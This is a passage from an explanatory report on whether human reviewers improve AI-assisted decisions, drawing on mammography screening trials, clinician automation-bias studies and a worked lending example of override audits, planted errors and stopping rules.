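| Two radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The panel gave a lot of weight to agreement between two radiologists. Based on counts from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, it recalled 360 of the 629 women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI, and about 9 had cancer. It recalled only 244 of the 632 women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, and about 61 had cancer. Agreement between two radiologists was much weaker evidence of cancer than agreement between a radiologist and the AI, as one would expect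 if radiologists share some of their false alarms.

The panel recalled few women on the AI's flag alone, but more than a fifth of them had cancer. The panel may have held the AI's flags to a stricter standard and dismissed some real cancers. It may also be that most of these flags marked plainly harmless findings and only a few marked plainly suspicious ones. The researchers plan to check how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer, which should help settle the question.

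### Letting the AI decide how many people look

In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 to determine how many radiologists would read it. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. A control group had standard double reading. The AI scored the mammograms independently of the radiologists, but it also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the radiologists' readings weren't independent of the AI.

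PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, combined two of the arrangements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before they started reading. For the most suspicious mammograms, a "safety net" appeared only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram to be normal. Of the two, only the tag could therefore influence the radiologist's first judgment.

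| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers between screenings per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

(MASAI's recall figures come from an interim analysis of about 80,000 women.)

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports MASAI's final results, including the cancers that women developed between screenings. Counting these cancers matters because a programme could detect more cancers merely by finding harmless ones. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could be chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse. Screening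 caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44%.

This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can match or outperform two radiologists without it, while doing far fewer readings. No group relied on the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on it.

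PRAIM is weaker evidence because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it mainly for mammograms it had tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to adjust for this statistically. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the more precise estimates of AI's benefit come from studies without random assignment, a pattern that confounding would produce.

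PRAIM's records are still useful for comparing the two kinds of review. In the AI group, the safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 mammograms they had called normal. They changed their minds about 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two unnecessary recalls for each cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts they rejected.

Radiologists also overrode the AI's "normal" tag, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer. Ignoring reading time, those overrides were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, which some people may well think it is. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the AI group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than the control group's,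 with 15.0% fewer recalls.

### Helping reviewers notice wrong advice

Training alone doesn't protect reviewers from bad recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those shown deliberately wrong AI suggestions still scored significantly lower than those shown correct ones.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) test whether a cue can help. The cue gave physicians information meant to set their expectations about the AI's accuracy and marked each recommendation with a coloured signal, where green meant high confidence. The study randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work through six written cases with or without the cue. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained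 deliberate, clinically significant errors.

The coloured signal is the more promising part, because it gives physicians a reason to doubt one recommendation and not another. A general warning can only make them more sceptical of every recommendation. That does little harm when half the recommendations are wrong, as in this trial, but much more when errors are rare.

If the signal does predict errors, a hospital could also use it to choose which cases to review.

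Explanations are another possible aid. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

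Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7 points compared with the list. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong.

Their figures on wrong advice only partly support this. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30% of the time, and those who saw a bare diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems safer than a list, but no better than a bare diagnosis at helping radiologists catch errors.

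Some of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first diagnosis was counted. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but not on the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so their review did not improve on the AI with any of the formats.

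### Why better AI may get less scrutiny

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and that effort is less likely to be worthwhile when the AI is usually right. Dell'Acqua models this trade-off in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a careful check always reveals the right answer, but takes enough effort that the reviewer will do it only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right, checking adds 25 points, so the reviewer checks. If the AI has an 85% chance, checking would add only 15 points, so the reviewer accepts the recommendation without checking. The final decisions are then right 100% of the time with the less accurate AI and 85% of the time with the more accurate one.

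Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 CVs for a software job and chose candidates based on their mathematical ability. The CVs came from a survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Recruiters given AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it first. The figures below are the averages for recruiters without AI plus the measured effects.

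| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

The recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each CV than those with the 75% AI, but about as much as recruiters with no AI. The worse AI may therefore have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them work less. The difference in accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) on a 10-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were.

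Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may get better results from people by giving them a less accurate AI. But in this experiment, letting the 85% accurate AI decide alone would have worked much better, since no group of recruiters with an imperfect AI came within nine points of its accuracy. The advice makes more sense where reviewers have access to additional information and need a reason to look for it. Bonuses or penalties alone may not give them that reason. These recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy, and the Zhejiang loan officers showed more signs of fatigue after their company began to penalise bad loans.

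The more accurate the AI, the fewer errors reviewers encounter. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found a cancer in about 1 of every 7,700 mammograms tagged as normal. A radiologist reading 100 of these a day would find a cancer about every 15 working weeks. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Reading them faster is probably a sensible use of time, but it leaves little chance of spotting something subtle.

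Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. TinyFish cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which the odds that a clinician would accept an alert were 30% lower for each additional alert during a patient's visit. At a hospital where a new records system increased drug alerts sixfold, acceptance of the most serious alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%.

### Errors corrected per hour of review

An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can compare plans by how many errors each hour of review corrects, after subtracting the right answers it spoils. If a review takes *m* minutes, the AI is wrong on a share *e* of the reviewed cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and spoils a share *s* of the right answers, the net gain per hour is

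(60 / *m*) × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*].

Suppose lending software decides 1,000 applications a day and gets 50 wrong, and the lender has 10 hours of underwriters' time. The underwriters could skim every file, read the 200 files on which the software is least confident, or phone the applicants in the 50 least confident cases. Assume that, among the cases they review, they correct 20% of errors by skimming, 50% by reading and 80% by phoning, and wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions whichever method they use.

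| Plan | Minutes per case | Errors among the cases | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 | 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| Read 200 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Phone 50 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Skimming everything takes 10 hours and achieves almost nothing, but only this plan lets the lender say that a person looked at every application. Reading 200 files works about as well as phoning 50 applicants. At $60 an hour for an underwriter's time, reading the 200 files costs about $45 per net error corrected, which is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs the lender more.

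If a better model halved the errors in every group, skimming would do harm, correcting 5 errors but making almost 10 right answers wrong. The other two plans would still help, but the gain would fall to just under 0.6 net errors corrected per hour, and the cost per net error corrected would more than double. The lender should then review fewer cases, unless its underwriters can find errors more quickly.

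The choice also depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its mistakes. If it didn't predict them at all, the 200 files would contain only 10 errors, and reading them would yield a net gain of about 0.3 per hour. Phoning 50 applicants would yield about 0.15.

In PRAIM, the reading time per cancer found differed between two groups of cases by an estimated factor of more than 500. Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read a mammogram tagged as normal, so reading all 154,891 of them twice in the AI group would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. Reviewing the safety net's 2,233 alerts, at a median of 99 seconds each, would take about 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each of its 204 cancers. Both estimates leave out the time that panels spent on these cases, but including it could hardly eliminate so large a difference.

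## Measuring whether a review stage improves decisions

A lender can estimate in advance how many of the AI's errors its underwriters will correct and how many correct recommendations they will wrongly overturn, but it should measure both once review has started. To do that, it needs to know what would have happened to each case without the underwriter.

### What to record for each case

The table shows a record for an applicant whose new job the software didn't know about.

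| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, score and software version | Refuse, 604, version 3 | Shows what the software would have done alone |
| Judgment before seeing the recommendation | Refuse | Shows what the underwriter made of the file unaided |
| Final decision | Approve | Identifies overrides |
| Reason | Income is about to rise | Separates errors from other aims, such as fairness |
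| Additional information and its source | Better-paid job starts Monday (phone call, offer letter) | Shows what the software lacked |
| Time spent | 14 minutes | Gives the cost |
| Later outcome | Repaid in full | Shows whether the override was right |

Underwriters should record their reasons when they decide, because a good reason for an approval is easy to find after the applicant has repaid. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the UK regulator ICO expects organisations to log each override with its reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording reasons for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Having underwriters record a judgment before they see the recommendation is slow, so a lender might require it only for a random sample of cases.

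### Why simple rates don't show a gain

Suppose three underwriters each review an AI's recommendations on 1,000 applications and override 50. The first is right in 30 of the overrides, the second in 25 and the third in 20. Compared with accepting every recommendation, the first underwriter makes 10 more right decisions, the second makes the same number and the third makes 10 fewer. Yet all three have an override rate of 5% and an agreement rate of 95%.

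An underwriter who has only the file has no good reason to override software that already makes the best possible use of it, even though some of the software's recommendations will be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, therefore goes too far in claiming that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing.

Review time is also an unreliable measure. A decision made in one second can't have involved much review, but an underwriter who spends 20 minutes rereading a file may find nothing useful in it. Even the share of errors caught is misleading by itself, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation catches every error but also rejects all the correct recommendations.

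The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests tracking override frequency, error detection and the effect of oversight on the quality of decisions. The last of these is the hardest to measure. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can complete a checklist without having effective oversight. Testing whether reviewers catch errors is more informative, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply elsewhere.

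### A review trial and an override audit

Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases. Underwriters override 5% of its recommendations, and 60% of those overrides are right. In 1,000 cases, they correct 30 errors and introduce 20, so accuracy rises to 91%. The lender could detect this gain in two ways.

In a review trial, the lender randomly assigns each case either to review or to the software alone, then compares the accuracy of the two groups. Let *p*₁ be accuracy without review and *p*₂ accuracy with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

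*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases. With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.91, that is about 13,500 per group, or 27,000 in total. The lender would expect 1,350 errors without review and 1,215 with it. The difference is 135, and chance alone typically moves it by about 48 in either direction.

In an override audit, underwriters review every case, and the lender checks each override against a reference standard. For a yes-or-no decision, the question is whether more than half of the overrides are right. If the true share is *q*, the audit needs about

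*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*q* − 0.5)²

overrides. With *q* = 0.60, that is 194 overrides, which the lender would collect from about 3,900 reviewed cases.

| Overrides that are right | Gain in accuracy | Trial: cases per group | Audit: overrides | Audit: reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.5 points | 55,200 | 783 | 15,700 |
| 60% | 1 point | 13,500 | 194 | 3,900 |
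| 70% | 2 points | 3,200 | 47 | 900 |

The audit needs fewer cases than the trial because it compares two answers to the same case. When the underwriter accepts the recommendation, the two answers are identical and review has made no difference to accuracy. The trial compares different applicants, so chance differences between the groups obscure the effect of review. Medical researchers use the same principle when they give two tests to the same patients. McNemar's test uses only the patients on whom the two tests disagree. *Operating with Data* explains it with 36 patients who had both a CT and an MRI scan.

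Both formulas treat cases as independent. That is reasonable if the lender wants to evaluate its current underwriters, but predicting how new underwriters would perform requires data from many underwriters, not just many overrides.

### What an override audit misses

An audit of overrides measures how much review changes accuracy, but not how accurate the final decisions are. If the lender assumed that every accepted recommendation was right, it would put final accuracy at 98% instead of 91%. It would also conclude that underwriters had caught every error, when they had caught 30 out of 100. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess medical tests without a perfect standard, advises against a similar shortcut, in which researchers retest only the patients on whom two tests disagree. The lender must also check a random sample of accepted recommendations to find errors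 that both the software and the underwriter made.

The audit's result depends on the accuracy of the reference standard. If a panel of senior underwriters judges the overrides and gets 10% of them wrong at random, a true success rate of 60% will look like 58%, and the audit will need about 300 overrides instead of 194. A panel that tends to side with its colleagues could make useless overrides look good, so it shouldn't know which answer came from the software.

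Because of selective labels, the lender has no outcome to check when an underwriter turns an approval into a refusal. A trial can avoid this problem by comparing profit per application, which is known for everyone because a refused applicant earns the lender nothing. It can also measure effects that an audit of decisions leaves out, such as applicants giving up while waiting for a review. But profit varies a lot between loans, so the trial might need even more cases.

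The law may complicate a trial. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, under the ICO's draft guidance human involvement has to include assessing every decision about a person, and spot checks aren't enough. In the UK, a lender's unreviewed group would therefore receive solely automated decisions, which give people extra rights.

### When reviewers change with experience

A trial that lasts a few weeks may not predict what reviewers will do after a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had tried to measure changes in behavior over time. They propose separating four effects. To illustrate these, suppose four groups of underwriters judge similar applications in the same month.

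| Underwriters' experience with the software | Accuracy this month |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it for the first time | 86% |
| Have had it for a year | 83% |
| Had it for a year, but not this month | 77% |

The immediate effect of the software is a gain of 6 points (86 − 80). The habituation effect is a loss of 3 points (83 − 86), perhaps because underwriters have become less careful. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 3 points (83 − 80). The skilling effect is a loss of 3 points (77 − 80), which suggests that underwriters have lost some of their own ability.

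All four effects come from comparing people with people, so a lender deciding whether to keep review must also measure how accurate the software is alone. If the software is right 85% of the time, decisions made with review are one percentage point more accurate than the software at first, but two points less accurate a year later.

Many trials show each person the recommendation on a random selection of their cases. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this design can give the wrong answer if past exposure changes behaviour, because people see fewer recommendations in the trial than in normal use. In one of their models, people agree with the software more as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. Suppose full exposure would eventually raise agreement by 10 percentage points, but a trial that shows half the recommendations raises it by only 5. If the software is right 90% of the time,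 each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy, so the trial understates the software's benefit by 4 points. If people instead become annoyed by its mistakes and ignore it more, the trial overstates the benefit.

Their solution is a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the software, some never do, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. This allows researchers to estimate all four effects. In simulations of growing agreement, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising single cases only when there were enough decision-makers. The minimum ranged from 175 to 3,700, depending on how much past exposure mattered. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

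Few lenders have that many underwriters. A lender with 20 could repeat the override audit every few months and track the success rate. A fall would show that review had become less useful, but not whether the cause was habit or harder applications.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Some decisions, such as university admissions, have no right answer to check against. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether arbitrary differences in an algorithm's score affected who got into a selective American university.

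Researchers trained two models to predict admission from the same kinds of data, one using a single year of past applications and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate, but on a scale from 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. No applicant got a score from a model known to be worse, which made the experiment easier to justify than giving some applicants deliberately low scores.

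Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point.

However, one percentage point is a large difference here, because only about 4.0% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The data are therefore compatible with the higher score raising an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers don't simply follow the score, but the score's effect could still be large enough to matter to applicants.

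The result also doesn't show that the officers made good decisions, since officers who never looked at the score would have passed the test too. The researchers note that officers may have given the score little weight or may have sensibly discounted small differences. The officers also had recommendation letters, which the models lacked, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Underwriters who see a firm "refuse" might respond differently. A lender could check for rubber-stamping by running the same test with two equally good credit models, without waiting for loans to mature.

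### Planted errors

When real errors are rare, an organisation can plant some. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends starting from a case with a verified answer and making one known change, so that it is clear what the reviewer should find. A lender could take a sound recommendation to approve, switch it to "refuse", and see whether the underwriter objects. The lender must stop the planted recommendation from affecting a real applicant.

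In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. They kept 26 of these errors, which anyone could check by watching the video. The experts noticed 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They often noticed an error without changing their score, so reviewers who catch errors in a test won't necessarily correct their decisions.

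A test of a review stage should count the right recommendations that reviewers override as well as the wrong ones they correct, and the result depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong. Suppose reviewers override wrong recommendations 44% of the time and right ones 10% of the time. If a test plants errors in half of 100 recommendations, they correct 22 and spoil 5, a net gain of 17. In daily work, where the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the same reviewers correct about 4 and spoil 9, a net loss of about 5. An organisation should therefore recalculate the test results at the system's real error rate before drawing conclusions about review.

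Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining the two rates into a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of false alarms),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 44% of errors with 10% false alarms has a *d*′ of about 1.1. So does one who catches 70% with 27% false alarms, who is quicker to object but no better at telling right from wrong. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error is about 0.25, so small differences between reviewers mean little. Gan and Gan also advise testing the same people with and without their usual automated aid, to see whether their own skill is fading.

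Planted errors have to look real, and they show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Airports have used them for years, by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. In the EU, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the images. But other screeners there rated 34% of the images as unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the images because they looked fake. A lender can reduce this problem by planting errors its software has actually made.

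A planted error that is visible in the file tests only how well underwriters read the file. To test whether they look for additional information, the lender could create a fictional applicant whose file looks sound and arrange for anyone who phones the listed employer to be told that the applicant left last month.

### Which errors, and for whom

A review stage can improve decisions on average but make them worse for some of the people affected. In the example below, underwriters override 50 of 1,000 recommendations and are right in 30, as before.

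| Applicants | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in group A | 30 | 24 | 6 | +2.25 points |
| 200 in group B | 20 | 6 | 14 | −4 points |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 | +1 point |

Reviewers can widen or narrow racial gaps. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommended default to impose harsher bail terms when the defendant was Black. They also cite a study of child protection screeners in Allegheny County, which found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% with the screeners' decisions.

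Within each group, the lender should also count overrides to approve and overrides to refuse separately. Small groups produce few overrides, so the lender may have to audit those groups for longer. An audit of 3,900 cases would include about 78 overrides from group B, enough to detect a success rate as low as 30% but not one of 45%.

### New information or a better reading of the file

If review improves decisions, the lender needs to know whether the gain comes from additional information or from a better reading of the same file. If reviewers are reading the file better, the lender may be able to build their method into the software.

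If the case records for most of the successful overrides mention a phone call or a new document, additional information is probably why they succeeded. But people can't always say what changed their minds, and an underwriter who had already decided to approve may mention a phone call that made no difference.

An experiment gives a better answer. The lender randomly assigns some cases to underwriters who may use only the software's inputs and its recommendation, and others to underwriters who may also make calls and request documents. If the file-only group improves on the software's recommendations, it must be by reading the file better or weighing the errors differently. The difference between the two groups shows how much the additional information adds.

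| | Gain with the file only | Gain with calls and documents | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information matters | 0 points | 1 point | Keep the calls, or add their results to the software's inputs |
| Reading matters | 1 point | 1 point | Improve the software and stop making the calls |
| Both matter | 0.5 points | 1 point | Improve the software, then test again |

If underwriters override about 5% of cases in both groups, detecting a one-point difference between the gains takes about 7,800 cases per group. A lender with fewer cases can start by applying the swapping test to its records to look for information the software lacks. It can also train a new model on the software's inputs and see how many of the underwriters' corrections the model would have made on cases held back from training. Corrections that the model reproduces didn't require additional information.

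### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who run a review stage can nearly always find a reason to continue it, so before the lender sees any results, it should decide which ones would change its mind. *Human review* similarly calls for organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan. For an audit of 194 overrides, the rule might be as follows.

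| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| 111 or more right, and the gain is worth its cost | Keep review |
| 84 to 110 right | Extend the audit once, to a number set in advance |
| 83 or fewer right | End review, or redesign it if the law requires a reviewer |
| Clear gain in only one kind of case | Narrow review to those cases and confirm the gain on new ones |
| Clear loss for one group | Redesign review, even if average accuracy rises |

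At the limits of 83 and 111, the result differs from an even split by more than chance would easily explain. The lender should count only at the planned times. If it checked every week and acted the first time the tally crossed a limit, it would often act on a chance result.

A review stage can improve decisions and still cost more than the improvement is worth. At three minutes a file, reviewing 3,900 applications takes 195 hours and costs $11,700 at $60 an hour. If review raises the share of correct decisions by one percentage point, the lender gets 39 more correct decisions, at $300 each. When some errors cost more than others, the lender should set its limits by the money saved or lost rather than the number of correct overrides.

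Before it ends review, the lender also has to consider who would take over if the software failed. Gan and Gan point out that a promise to retrain people later doesn't help with decisions that can't wait. In their example, staff lose 10% of their checking ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, so the organisation needs to start with about 37% more ability than its minimum requirement. A lender could maintain some of that ability by having a few underwriters keep judging a random sample of applications unaided, which would also show whether the software was getting worse.

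An audit result applies to one version of the software and one way of working. The EDPS's checklist includes reassessing oversight whenever the system is updated. Better software leaves underwriters fewer errors to correct, so the lender should repeat the audit after each update.
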